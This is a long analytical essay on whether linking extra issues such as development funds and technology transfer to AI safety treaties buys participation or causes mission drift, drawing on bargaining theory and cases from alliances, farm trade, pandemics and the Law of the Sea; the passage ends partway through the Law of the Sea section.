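# Issue linkage in AI treaty bargaining: does adding issues buy participation or cause mission drift?

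## What issue linkage is and why narrow treaties attract wider demands

Issue linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another in negotiations between states. A government that cares little about a proposed treaty may sign it anyway if the same deal brings money, technology or a rule that it wants elsewhere. The practice is old. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983), an early academic study of it, cites a French manual for diplomats from 1716. Researchers have studied linkage mainly in talks on trade, the environment and the oceans. Its use in talks on artificial intelligence is newer, and it is difficult there because the governments most worried about dangerous systems often want different things from those whose signatures they seek.

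In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The signatories want companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators. They also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Other proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI capabilities from advancing towards superintelligence, and would verify each other's compliance. Such an agreement needs limits on training and some way of seeing inside data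 centres, where developers train and run their models.

Other governments bring different demands to the negotiations. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asked for national control over training data, a global fund for AI infrastructure, compulsory technology transfer and help for workers affected by AI. Bias is another complaint. Vukosi Marivate, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, pointed out that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, as the Berliner Zeitung reported in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. A diplomat who wants a short treaty on dangerous models has to decide how to respond to these requests, which are largely about other issues.

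### The terms of a linked bargain

Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defined linkage as a state making its conduct on one issue depend on what another state does in a different area. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Macron of France proposed such a link in November 2026. He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, an AI safety statement his government had promoted. His proposal shows that linkage can be a threat as well as the reward people tend to picture.

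A *package deal* is a negotiation in which states must accept or reject all the issues together. For example, a state that wants the technology fund must also accept the inspections. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call the requirement that agreements span several issues "tie-in". A *side payment* is money, technology or another benefit that a state receives in return for joining or complying, as when richer members pay for a computing centre in a country that admits inspectors. A *mandate* is the set of purposes and powers that states give to an agreement or an organisation; "receive incident reports and publish a yearly summary" would be a narrow one. A *necessary party* is a state without which the agreement cannot achieve its purpose, such as the United States or China for a limit on frontier training.

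In AI talks the side payment is usually benefit sharing (giving other states access to AI systems, computing power, skills or revenue) or capacity building (training, equipment and advice that help a state use or govern the technology). How much the giver has to give up depends on what "access" means. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the UN scientific panel's view that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. The panel also holds that open models, rented computing power and well-chosen local data can produce useful language models at modest cost. If the panel is right, a leading state could meet many demands for access without handing over the frontier systems that a security treaty is supposed to contain.

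Researchers also distinguish substantive links from tactical ones. *The Role of Issues in Negotiation* reviews this distinction, along with the choice between settling issues one at a time and building packages. A link is substantive when one issue affects the other. For example, a country cannot report AI incidents if it employs nobody who can recognise one. A link is tactical when the issues are connected only in the bargaining. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, records the political scientist Robert Rothstein's judgement that linking many commodities in the trade talks of the 1970s was essentially a tactic to hold together the Group of 77, the main negotiating coalition of developing countries at the United Nations. In practice the two kinds of link are hard to tell apart, and each side has an interest in classifying them in its own favour.

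### Why a security agreement looks beyond the leading powers

A treaty between two states is simpler to write than one among fifty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting with an executive council of the United States and China, arguing that a small number of parties keeps the agreement responsive. But the plan is also to bring in other states that have significant power or "specific leverage over AI development".

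One reason narrow treaties attract wider demands is that the activity they restrict can move to countries that haven't signed. *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes the problem for climate agreements. A country that stays outside can free-ride, benefiting from members' emission cuts without making its own. The temptation grows when there is leakage, which means that outsiders pollute more in response to members' restraint. The AI counterpart would be a developer that meets a training limit at home and builds its next data centre in a country outside the treaty.

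Inspectors also need a state's consent to enter its facilities. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. An agency on that model needs the consent of every state with relevant facilities, and the list grows as companies build abroad. Supply chains add more states, because chips, the machines that make them and the minerals in them come from different countries, any of which may be able to tighten or loosen a limit on computing power.

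Another argument concerns legitimacy. The UN justifies its AI Dialogue, in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), by arguing that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. The South Centre holds that no discussion is legitimate unless the Global South has an equal voice. This argument is weaker than the others at showing which countries a treaty needs, because a treaty can bind its members without everyone else's approval. But a government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to spend money and political capital on enforcing it.

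How many members an agreement needs therefore depends on what it obliges them to do. A limit on frontier training needs the few states whose companies can do it, plus any state that could plausibly host those companies. Incident reporting needs nearly everyone, because a model made in one country can cause harm in any other. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* repeats a World Bank count, cited by the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. On that evidence, many countries would have little capacity to report incidents. A training limit does not currently need states with no large data centre and no place in the chip supply chain, even if they have a fair claim to a voice.

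### What gives the other states bargaining power

A state that others need can demand a concession on another issue by delaying or blocking an agreement that they want. This tactic is called *hold-up*. The consensus rule, under which a text is adopted only if no state formally objects, extends this power to states that nobody strictly needs. The sponsors of a safety text could outvote a government that insists on a development fund if a majority were enough, but under consensus they must satisfy it, persuade it or wear it down. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, as saying that agreement among the UN's 193 members is "almost impossible".

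Consensus also protects opponents of linkage. In Carraro and Marchiori's model, the players must first agree unanimously to link two issues, and a cautious player agrees only if its worst possible result with linkage beats its best possible result without it. Real diplomats are seldom so strict, but richer states can still veto a fund, just as poorer states can veto a treaty without one.

Sponsors who tire of demands for wider terms can sign among themselves. Finland and Norway did roughly that with an appeal that had 22 signatories at launch and stayed open to others, so no objector could stop it. But the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. A coalition of the willing can escape hold-up by states it can do without, but not by the leading powers.

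States that block a treaty also lose something themselves, but some lose less than others. A small country that fears AI-driven cyberattacks has much more to lose if talks collapse than a government that regards the danger as invented. President Trump, for example, has called AI risks a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). A leading power may therefore be better placed to hold out for concessions than the developing countries whose demands get most of the attention. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes such a case. If the state ahead in AI has no interest in an equal treaty, the state behind could offer it concessions until joining became worthwhile.

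### Agenda scope, operative authority and mission drift

A long agenda does not prove that an institution has drifted from its mission, though arguments about linkage often treat it as proof. *Agenda scope* is the range of subjects that a text or forum covers, whether or not it has power over them. *Operative authority* is a body's power to spend, inspect, license, set rules or sanction. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, has a broad agenda scope. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) lists among its recurring themes the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and governments break no rule if they ignore its summary.

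Funding can be added to an agenda in the same way. In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, and the hosts' closing declaration called for a common framework on AI risks and a capacity-building fund with a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges. The Berliner Zeitung noted that the declaration named no donors. The safety proposal was no firmer. Gill had described the framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation, so there was no safety institution for development to take over.

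*Mission drift* is a shift of a body's money, staff or decisions away from its first purpose. A longer agenda alone is not drift. Signs of drift may appear in budget shares, staff jobs, the governing board's decisions and the powers the body uses, but these signs can mislead. Suppose states create an agency to inspect data centres, and in its early years it spends 70 million dollars of a 100 million budget on inspection. Ten years later it spends 70 million of 200 million, and the new money pays for training courses in developing countries. Inspection has fallen from 70% of the budget to 35%, yet the agency can pay for as much inspection as before (leaving inflation aside). The case for drift would be far stronger if inspection spending had dropped to 40 million, if managers had moved inspectors to the training courses, or if the agency had stopped demanding entry to sites for fear of offending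 the governments it trains.

Drift in this sense need not be improper, since members may choose it openly and for good reasons. The term describes where the effort went, not whether the change was worth making.

Three questions make it possible to compare agreements as different as the law of the sea and a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals:

1. Who joined, or stayed out, because of the added issues?
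2. What did the negotiators delay or give up in order to include them?
3. What did the resulting body then do, and did it gain real powers beyond its first purpose?

The first question is difficult mainly because it is about causation. Governments have good reason to exaggerate what they need in return for joining, and a state that signs after a concession might have signed anyway. The evidence is stronger when a state had refused to join, named its condition and signed once the others met it. The second question covers a kind of damage that the word "drift" leaves out. If negotiators drop an inspection clause to win over reluctant states, they weaken the treaty before there is any organisation to drift. On the third question, budgets and records of decisions are better evidence than preambles.

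### Two opposed claims and a third

Supporters of bundling argue that it attracts participants a security agreement could not get any other way. In Carraro and Marchiori's account, some countries gain from cooperation on one issue and others from cooperation on another, so a joint agreement may benefit all of them when two separate ones would not. Bundling can also reduce free-riding. A safer world benefits members and outsiders alike, but members can close a shared computing centre to outsiders, so a state that stays out of the linked agreement misses out on the centre even though it still benefits from the added safety.

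Opponents reply that bundling guarantees mission drift, because each added issue brings officials and beneficiaries who will defend its budget, and each state that joined for the fund then has a say in how the organisation spends its money. Haas reports that Rothstein saw a similar danger in any single global regime that contained every issue. Rothstein preferred separate regimes that shared a commitment to meeting developing countries' aspirations, so that the Group of 77's broadest demands would not spread to every item on the agenda. A related worry appears in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which lists joint decision-making, access and benefit-sharing among the drawbacks for the United States of bringing allies into a shared AI project.

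Adding issues could both buy participation and cause mission drift in the same treaty. A fund might bring in a state that the agreement needed and, ten years later, absorb the money meant for inspectors. Evidence can test the stronger claims that adding issues guarantees drift and that it is always necessary for participation. One organisation that took on an added issue and kept doing its original job would refute the first claim, and one narrow treaty that attracted every state it needed would refute the second. Theory does not settle the matter, since Sebenius found that adding issues can create room for agreement or destroy it.

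A third view holds that development is the purpose of AI cooperation for most states, so it is not an added issue. The terms on which UN members set up the Global Dialogue support this view. As quoted in CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, they include helping AI contribute to the sustainable development goals and closing digital divides. The consultations before the first meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, also support it. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that capacity building is the foundation of governance, because safe and accountable AI needs trained regulators, auditors and incident responders.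 That argument should matter even to someone who cares only about safety, though it justifies spending on regulators and testers more readily than spending on AI for farming or schools.

Taken without limit, the third view would make drift impossible by definition, because any spending on development would serve the mission. Judging each body by the first purpose in its founding text avoids this problem. By that test, a UN Dialogue that spends its sessions on digital divides is doing its job, but a frontier inspectorate that did the same would have drifted. Where a founding text names both safety and development, either can crowd out the other. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was concerned about development being crowded out when he urged developing countries in September 2026 to make sure that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", as Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*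 reported.

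## How adding an issue can make or break an agreement

Whether an added issue brings states in or drives them away depends on what it is worth to each of them. Nobody knows those values in real talks, so the example here is invented. Four states, A, B, C and D, are considering a treaty that would let inspectors into data centres. A and B are rich and worried about dangerous AI systems. C and D are poorer, and for them inspection mostly means expense and intrusion. Each number in the table is a state's gain compared with having no treaty, so a state signs only if its number is above zero.

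| Terms of the treaty | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | 6 | 5 | −1 | −2 | C and D refuse |
| Inspections and a fund | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | All four sign |
| Inspections, a fund and a third issue | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | A leaves |
| Inspections and a payment to C only | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | A, B and C sign; D stays outside |

Assume at first that inspections are useless unless all four states join. The inspection treaty would then produce a combined gain of 8, but A and B would receive all of it and C and D would lose, so there would be no treaty. Adding a training fund that costs A and B 2 each and is worth 2 to C and 3 to D solves the problem, because all four states then gain. The fund can be worth more than it costs if, for example, trained engineers are scarcer in D than in A.

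C and D then ask for a third issue, compulsory transfer of technology. It is worth 1 to C and 2 to D and makes no difference to B, but it lowers A's payoff by 5 because A's companies own most of the technology. A's total falls to −1, so A leaves. Since the treaty needed A, the other three lose everything they had gained, including the fund. C and D therefore end up worse off for having made the demand. A could have given them the 3 that the transfer was worth to them in return for dropping it, and still come out at 1.

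In the last row, the treaty no longer needs D, which has no large data centre and no prospect of hosting one. C is the only reluctant state whose participation is required. A and B pay 1 each, which C values at 2, and leave D outside. The combined gain is 10, against 9 when all four states joined, because D no longer bears the burden of inspections that protect nobody. D loses the 1 it would have gained and might reasonably call that unfair, but the universal fund cost more to get inspectors into the data centres that matter.

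Whether adding an issue helps or breaks an agreement depends on which states the agreement needs and how heavily the issue would burden them. The number of issues matters much less, because those states may stay in a long treaty if the added provisions burden them little, but reject a short one over a single burdensome clause.

The example also shows how much room there is for hold-up. In the last row, C needs a payment of just over 1 to make signing worthwhile, while A and B together gain 11 from C's signature. Any payment between 1 and 11 could therefore leave all three better off, if A and B can agree on how to split it, but the arithmetic doesn't determine the amount.

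### Trading concessions and using leverage

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the theory of exchange to explain why linkage could help. Two governments that care about different issues can both gain if each gives way on the issue it cares about less, just as two people who value two goods differently can both gain by swapping them. The fund in the example is a trade of this kind.

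But Tollison and Willett saw this as an additional reason for linkage. Most of the well-known cases of their time looked to them like attempts by states to extend bargaining or veto power from one area into others. President Nixon's dealings with Japan fit that description. He and Henry Kissinger got Tokyo to accept limits on its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945. American textile makers faced similar competition from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, and Washington had comparable leverage over all three, but Nixon refused to link security and trade in those cases.

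The same demand can reflect both motives. If accepting inspectors leaves C worse off by 2 and it asks for 10 in return, 2 of that compensates for its loss and the other 8 comes from using its bargaining position. An outsider who doesn't know C's real loss can't tell how much of the demand is compensation, which is one reason arguments about "blackmail" in treaty talks are rarely resolved.

Sebenius treated issues and parties as things that negotiators can add or remove during the talks. Such changes can help everyone, or they can let one side gain by using its power. In the table, dropping technology transfer removes an issue and leaving D outside removes a party, and diplomats who think only of what else to offer would overlook both options.

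He also warned that unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the costs of negotiating can change the calculation. Carraro and Marchiori note that Tollison and Willett also stressed the rise in transaction costs. The table leaves these costs out. Suppose that negotiating and running the fund costs each state 1 in lawyers, meetings and delay. The payoffs to C and D then drop from 1 to 0, so two of the four signatories no longer have a reason to join. Small margins are probably common in large negotiations, because rich states seldom offer much more than they think they have to.

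Haas argued that governments' objectives change as knowledge changes, and that the two together redefine what counts as an issue. Fixed payoffs can't show this. His argument helps distinguish substantive links from tactical ones. Suppose that inspectors in C report a serious fault and C has no regulator who can act on the report. A may conclude that training C's regulators is part of inspection. A first agreed to the training as a concession but would now want it for its own sake, so the link would no longer depend on the bargain. A tactical link still depends on the bargain, and the side that made the concession will look for a way out once it has what it wanted. Haas also thought that states could package issues too soon, and gave the ocean negotiations of the 1970s as his example. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes and rejects that verdict.

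### When states choose a wider treaty

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal tried to predict when states would choose a broad treaty over a narrow one. They treated a treaty's scope as a deliberate choice, along with who may join, how much to centralise, who controls decisions and how easily the rules can change.

They expect scope to widen as the number of states grows and their interests diverge, because states with different priorities have more to trade. In their example, environmental agreements, richer states that care about the environment often link it to development and technology when they need poorer states that care about it less to participate. They also expect wider scope when one group of states would receive most of the benefits and another would bear most of the costs, as in the first row of the table. A second issue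 can then compensate the losers.

They also predict that linking issues can deter cheating, since a state may be tempted to break a rule if nobody can punish it on that issue alone. Washington might give in to domestic pressure for a tariff on European wine, for instance, if it did not expect Europe to retaliate against American beef. Similarly, if an AI treaty had a computing centre attached, members could suspend a state's access for turning inspectors away. A side payment made at signing helps with participation but not with later compliance, whereas a benefit that lasts only as long as a state complies can help with both.

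Koremenos and colleagues argue that states should add issues only until the drawbacks of the next one roughly equal its benefits. Each extra issue makes bargaining harder, gives some state another chance to hold up the deal, and creates a risk that failure on one issue will spread to the others. This is a reasonable description of sensible behaviour but a weaker prediction, because almost any treaty fits it unless someone can measure those drawbacks without looking at the treaty that resulted. The argument also rests on what they call conjectures, which they based on a general theory of rational choice but did not formally derive.

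They expect states to restrict membership when cheating is a serious danger and to open it when the main dispute is over who gains. A treaty on dangerous AI could easily have both problems. The fear of cheating would then favour a small club, even though the dispute over benefits favours a large one with more issues to trade. The theory does not say which consideration should take priority.

### Tests on military alliances

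For a long time, the evidence that linkage works came mostly from case studies, which tend to examine treaties that states signed. To include failed negotiations, Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, combined new data on alliance talks that had collapsed with an existing database of alliance treaties. Alliances are useful for studying linkage because states usually negotiate defence and trade separately, so a trade offer during alliance talks is very likely to be a deliberate link.

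The design compares negotiations in which somebody offered an economic link with similar negotiations in which nobody did. This technique, called matching, is meant to avoid comparing, say, two friendly neighbours with two distant rivals in wartime. Each negotiation counts as one observation, however many states took part. Analysts often split negotiations into pairs of states, which can mislead. For example, Belgium and Turkey are allies because both belong to NATO along with the United States, and looking at those two countries alone would not explain their alliance.

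Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, gives the main estimate. Between 1860 and 1945, an offer to extend alliance talks to an economic issue raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. This estimate rests on few cases. The full data, which go back to 1815, contain 308 negotiations involving at least one European power, 181 of which ended in an alliance. Only 20 of the 308 included an economic offer, 12 about trade and 8 about aid.

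The data could also be missing some of linkage's failures, because historians may have had less reason to mention an offer when the talks came to nothing. Allowing for this, with a few assumptions about the missing offers, lowers the largest possible effect to 23 points. Matching cannot remove every doubt about cause and effect, because governments may make such offers mainly when they sense that a deal is close, and that private judgement is hard to find in a diplomatic history.

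From 1815 to 1859, negotiations that included a trade offer were 51 percentage points less likely to end in agreement. The sample is very small and the figure deserves little weight by itself, but there is a plausible reason why the effect was reversed in this period. Many European governments distrusted free trade and saw it as a British scheme. In 1816 Spain asked for British help against rebellions in its colonies, and Britain agreed on the condition that Spain open those colonies to trade. Spain refused. Britain considered the exchange reasonable, but for Spain it meant a further concession. A safety coalition could meet the same problem if it offers poorer countries subsidised access to its own companies' models and their governments regard that access as dependence.

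The dissertation also examines whether linkage makes states keep their promises, using buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought. Allies have good reason to abandon a buffer state because it is so likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances contained trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies took advantage of them less often. This fits the idea that a continuing benefit supports compliance, but powerful states may also have signed trade provisions with the buffer states they already meant to defend.

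### Tests on farm trade

A different kind of evidence comes from agriculture, on which governments hate to give way. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American agricultural negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999 to find out whether Japan and the EU opened their farm markets further when the talks tied agriculture to industry. An earlier version, Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, describes 267 cases, each a commodity under negotiation, and uses an ordered probit model, a statistical method for outcomes that fall into ranked categories.

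Two rounds of world trade talks show the difference between a weak link between issues and a strong one. Both had a formal mandate to treat their subjects as a single undertaking. But the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979 ended in ten optional agreements, so a country could decline the farm agreements and accept the rest. In the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994, the subjects stayed linked. Latin American governments walked out of a meeting in Brussels in 1990 and refused to negotiate on anything without a serious farm package. In 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the head of the trade organisation, put all the subjects into one draft text. In 1993 Japan agreed to end its ban on rice imports and to buy 7% of its rice abroad.

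Davis found that a formal link between sectors made major liberalisation substantially more likely in both Japan and Europe. She explains this through domestic politics. Farmers lobby hard against imports, and exporters of cars or machinery have little reason to oppose the farmers if the talks concern only beef. Once the exporters' own gains depend on a beef agreement, they have a reason to lobby for it. The link has to be credible, because exporters won't lobby for farm reform if they expect the industrial deal to pass anyway.

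The four-state table treats each state as having one payoff, but governments answer to groups with different payoffs, and a link can work by changing which groups get involved. The government may still have to compensate the losers. Japan, for example, passed a $6 billion package for rural areas when it ratified the Uruguay Round's farm agreement.

In Japan's case, a ruling that a policy broke trade law had more influence than any other factor, including linkage, while in Europe such rulings had no significant effect. The number of cases overstates the amount of independent evidence, because many commodities came up in the same trade round and shared the same linkage and political moment. Because the countries involved were already members of the trade system, the study shows that a package can extract deeper concessions from existing participants, but not that it can bring in new ones. Neither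 the alliance study nor the trade study measures what happened to an organisation's money or staff after the bargain, so they test the claim about participation but not the claim about drift.

### Hold-up in the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is an example of hold-up in which both sides need each other. Vaccine makers need samples and genetic sequences of a new pathogen quickly. An outbreak could start in any country, so nearly every state's cooperation could be necessary, while vaccine factories are concentrated in a few countries.

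Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories. It objected that foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians might never be able to afford. Other governments needed the samples, and in 2011 WHO members agreed on an influenza framework that paired the sharing of viruses with a share of the benefits.

The Pandemic Agreement extends that bargain to other pathogens with pandemic potential. Participating manufacturers are to make 20% of their production available to the WHO in real time during a pandemic emergency, and to donate at least half of that. The link is substantive because developing a vaccine depends on having a sample of the pathogen. Some proposals for AI treaties would similarly offer benefits in return for restraint, though access to a model is less closely tied to a training limit than a vaccine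 is to a pathogen sample.

Negotiators could not agree on how the exchange would work and missed their first deadline, in May 2024. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the main agreement and left the system for pathogen access and benefit sharing to an annex, which a working group was to present to the Assembly a year later. In committee, 124 countries voted for the agreement, none voted against it and 11 abstained. The United States, which had announced its withdrawal from the WHO, took no part in the final talks.

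The annex can hold up the whole agreement, because states cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. A government that is happy with the chapters on surveillance and health workers must therefore wait for a settlement on vaccine shares. This is the unravelling that Koremenos and colleagues describe, or at least the delay that comes before it. Splitting the text in two saved the main agreement from missing a second deadline, but the issues are still linked.

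Developing countries could be described as holding up the treaty to win vaccines, and countries with large drug industries as holding it up to get samples without firm obligations in return. Both descriptions fit the definition of hold-up, and which one a person prefers probably depends on whether they think free sharing of pathogens is the natural starting point. If poorer states dropped their demand and signed, they would lose their best chance of securing supplies, because their bargaining power is greatest before they promise to share.

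### Removing issues from the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, took the opposite approach with its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several other non-members joined the talks. Early drafts would have applied the same obligations to public authorities and private companies. The United States reportedly wanted the treaty to bind governments and let each state decide whether to cover companies, and some other participants took a similar view.

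The final text, which the organisation adopted in May 2024, covers the use of AI by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies' use of AI, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" and declaring what these are. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence.

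In terms of the invented example, the negotiators had removed most of the clause that left A worse off by 5. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed on the first day, in September 2024. This is better evidence than most because the demand came before the concession and the signature came after it. But a signature only signals an intention to join, and the Biden administration left office without ratifying.

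The concession also weakened the treaty, because private companies build nearly all the most capable AI systems, and national security agencies are among the users whose mistakes could do the most harm. Civil society groups complained during the talks that a treaty with both exceptions would miss much of what it was supposed to govern. The European Union lost less than it seemed to, since its own AI Act already bound companies in its market. The concession mattered more for countries with no such law, whose governments can now join with modest obligations on their companies.

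The convention created no inspectorate that could be diverted, so none of this was mission drift. But if the aim was to regulate powerful private developers, the negotiators gave up more of that aim than they would have by adding a chapter on training courses.

### From a clause to authority

Mission drift would occur after signing, a stage that bargaining theory barely covers. Suppose the four states adopt the treaty with the fund, and one clause reads "the agency shall help members build technical capacity". Several things have to happen before that clause gives the agency any power.

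The clause first needs money. If members give it a line in the regular budget, it will receive funds every year unless somebody objects. If they leave it to voluntary gifts, it may receive nothing, or one rich donor who likes it may make it grow much faster than most members expected. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, for example, began in 1951 with a three-year life and very little money for helping refugees directly. A grant from the Ford Foundation, a private American charity, let it run assistance projects and show governments what it could do, and more funds followed.

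Money pays for staff, who bring their own view of the work. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), and later in *Rules for the World* (2004), that international officials have their own authority, which comes from their expertise and their standing as impartial administrators. This authority lets them decide what kind of problem something is. A missing report from C could reflect evasion or a lack of skills. An agency full of inspectors will tend to suspect evasion and make a site visit, while an agency full of trainers may see a lack of skills and increase its training budget.

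Their study of the International Monetary Fund shows how this can widen an organisation's work without anyone planning it. When programmes to stabilise a country's finances fell short, the Fund's economists looked for causes in parts of the economy that their advice had not covered, then extended the advice to those parts.

The next issue is seats on the governing board. If each of the four states has one vote and a budget needs three, C and D can block the budget for inspectors until the fund grows. If votes depend on contributions, A and B control the outcome. Koremenos and colleagues expect states that contribute more to have more control, as they do at the World Bank. If a treaty uses a fund to recruit members and then gives them equal votes, they will continue the conference's bargaining at the board each time it sets a budget.

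The last step is reinterpreting the institution's mandate. The World Bank's founding articles require it to consider only economic factors and stay out of its members' politics. From 1990 its general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that it could work on governance where this affected economic development, and in 1996 its president, James Wolfensohn, made corruption a central concern. Neither move required amending the articles. Both were defensible because corruption harms economies, and it is hard to say at what point a court would have ruled that the Bank had exceeded its mandate.

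In "The World Bank's Mission Creep" (2001), Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, argued that it had taken on so many goals, from financial crises to the environment and the rule of law, that it was no longer manageable and its tasks had outgrown what any institution could carry out. She was an experienced insider with a case to make, so her account is more useful for showing how the pressure built up than for measuring it. She also blamed much of the problem on governments and campaigners who kept giving the Bank new work, which doesn't fit well with the view that drift comes from officials escaping the control of the governments they answer to.

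Koremenos and colleagues think states rarely let international institutions become significant independent actors, though they accept that states worry about agencies expanding their authority. Barnett and Finnemore think officials shape what states want, so later approval by members doesn't prove that members were in charge. The UN refugee agency's history supports parts of both views. Its officials pushed beyond its original limits, and the General Assembly repeatedly authorised what they were doing. Most of that growth was not mission drift, because helping refugees from new wars served the agency's original purpose. Barnett and Finnemore are more troubled by what came after decades of growing authority, when the agency's decisions moved away from protection and put more weight on sending refugees home. In their account, it helped return Rohingya to Burma in the 1990s under conditions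 that fell short of a free choice.

States can stop the process at any of these steps, though it gets harder as the process goes on. It is easiest when they are drafting the treaty. The Pandemic Agreement, for example, includes a provision that nothing in it gives the WHO's secretariat power to order lockdowns, vaccination mandates or travel bans, which rules out that reading before anyone has an interest in promoting it. When members set the budget, they can give the fund a separate account and bar transfers of inspection money into it. Once the agency has hired trainers and C and D depend on their courses, any cut would visibly hurt people and face organised opposition. The board can still protect inspection at that point, but only if the states that care about it have enough votes.

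Interpretation is the hardest step to reverse, because by then staff, budgets and expectations all depend on the wider reading. One remedy is to give the added function an expiry date, so that it lapses unless members renew it. Koremenos and colleagues list such sunset provisions among the ways states keep an agreement open to change. But these provisions can make a linked bargain harder to reach. C accepted inspectors in return for the fund, so if the fund can expire while the inspections continue, C will ask for more at the start or refuse to sign.

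## The Law of the Sea Convention: a package deal and its repair

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea governs almost every use of the oceans, from shipping and fishing to oil drilling and scientific research. States negotiated it as a single package between 1973 and 1982. Most industrial countries then stayed out because of one part, the rules on deep seabed mining, and joined only after a 1994 agreement rewrote them. The United States, whose objections shaped much of the rewriting, has still not joined.

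### From straits to the whole ocean

For about three centuries, coastal states controlled the sea up to three miles from shore, and ships of every nation sailed freely beyond that. *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation* (Kikugawa, 1999) describes how this arrangement broke down after the Second World War. The United States claimed the resources of its continental shelf well beyond three miles, and Chile, Peru and Ecuador claimed zones of 200 miles, mainly for their fish. UN conferences in 1958 and 1960 failed to settle the width of the territorial sea, the belt of water in which a coastal state is sovereign.

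By 1967 the prospect of wider territorial waters worried the Soviet Union as much as the United States, because both now had large navies. The Strait of Gibraltar is only eight miles wide. Three-mile limits on each shore left a two-mile corridor of international water in the middle, but twelve-mile limits would close it. Submarines would then have to surface in the strait, and military aircraft would need permission to fly over it. The two powers were willing to accept twelve miles if they kept free passage through straits, and they wanted to negotiate on little else.

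In the same year Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction should be the "common heritage of mankind". He was thinking of manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor. A book published two years earlier had estimated that the Pacific alone held 1.66 trillion tons of them and that mining them would be profitable. Most developing countries liked Pardo's idea, but it set some of them against each other, because every mile a coastal state added to its own zone left less seabed to share.

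States set the conference's agenda in 1970. Alan Beesley, who was later Canada's ambassador to the conference and chair of its drafting committee, writes in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* (1983) that the major powers wanted a "manageable package" of issues, while developing countries, along with Canada and Norway, thought the issues too closely connected to settle separately. The final agenda included fisheries, economic zones, pollution, marine research and seabed minerals. The United States gave way because, in Kikugawa's account, it expected a package to secure free navigation quickly in return for concessions elsewhere, particularly on seabed mining. The conference took until 1982 to adopt a text.

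### How the conference worked

Delegates first met in December 1973 and divided the work among three committees. One handled the seabed regime, another handled jurisdictional questions such as straits and coastal zones, and the third handled pollution, research and marine technology.

The negotiators wanted a single convention because separate treaties had failed before. The 1958 conference produced four, and governments joined the ones they liked. Beesley admitted that Canada ratified only the continental shelf treaty because it meant to change or act against the rules in the others.

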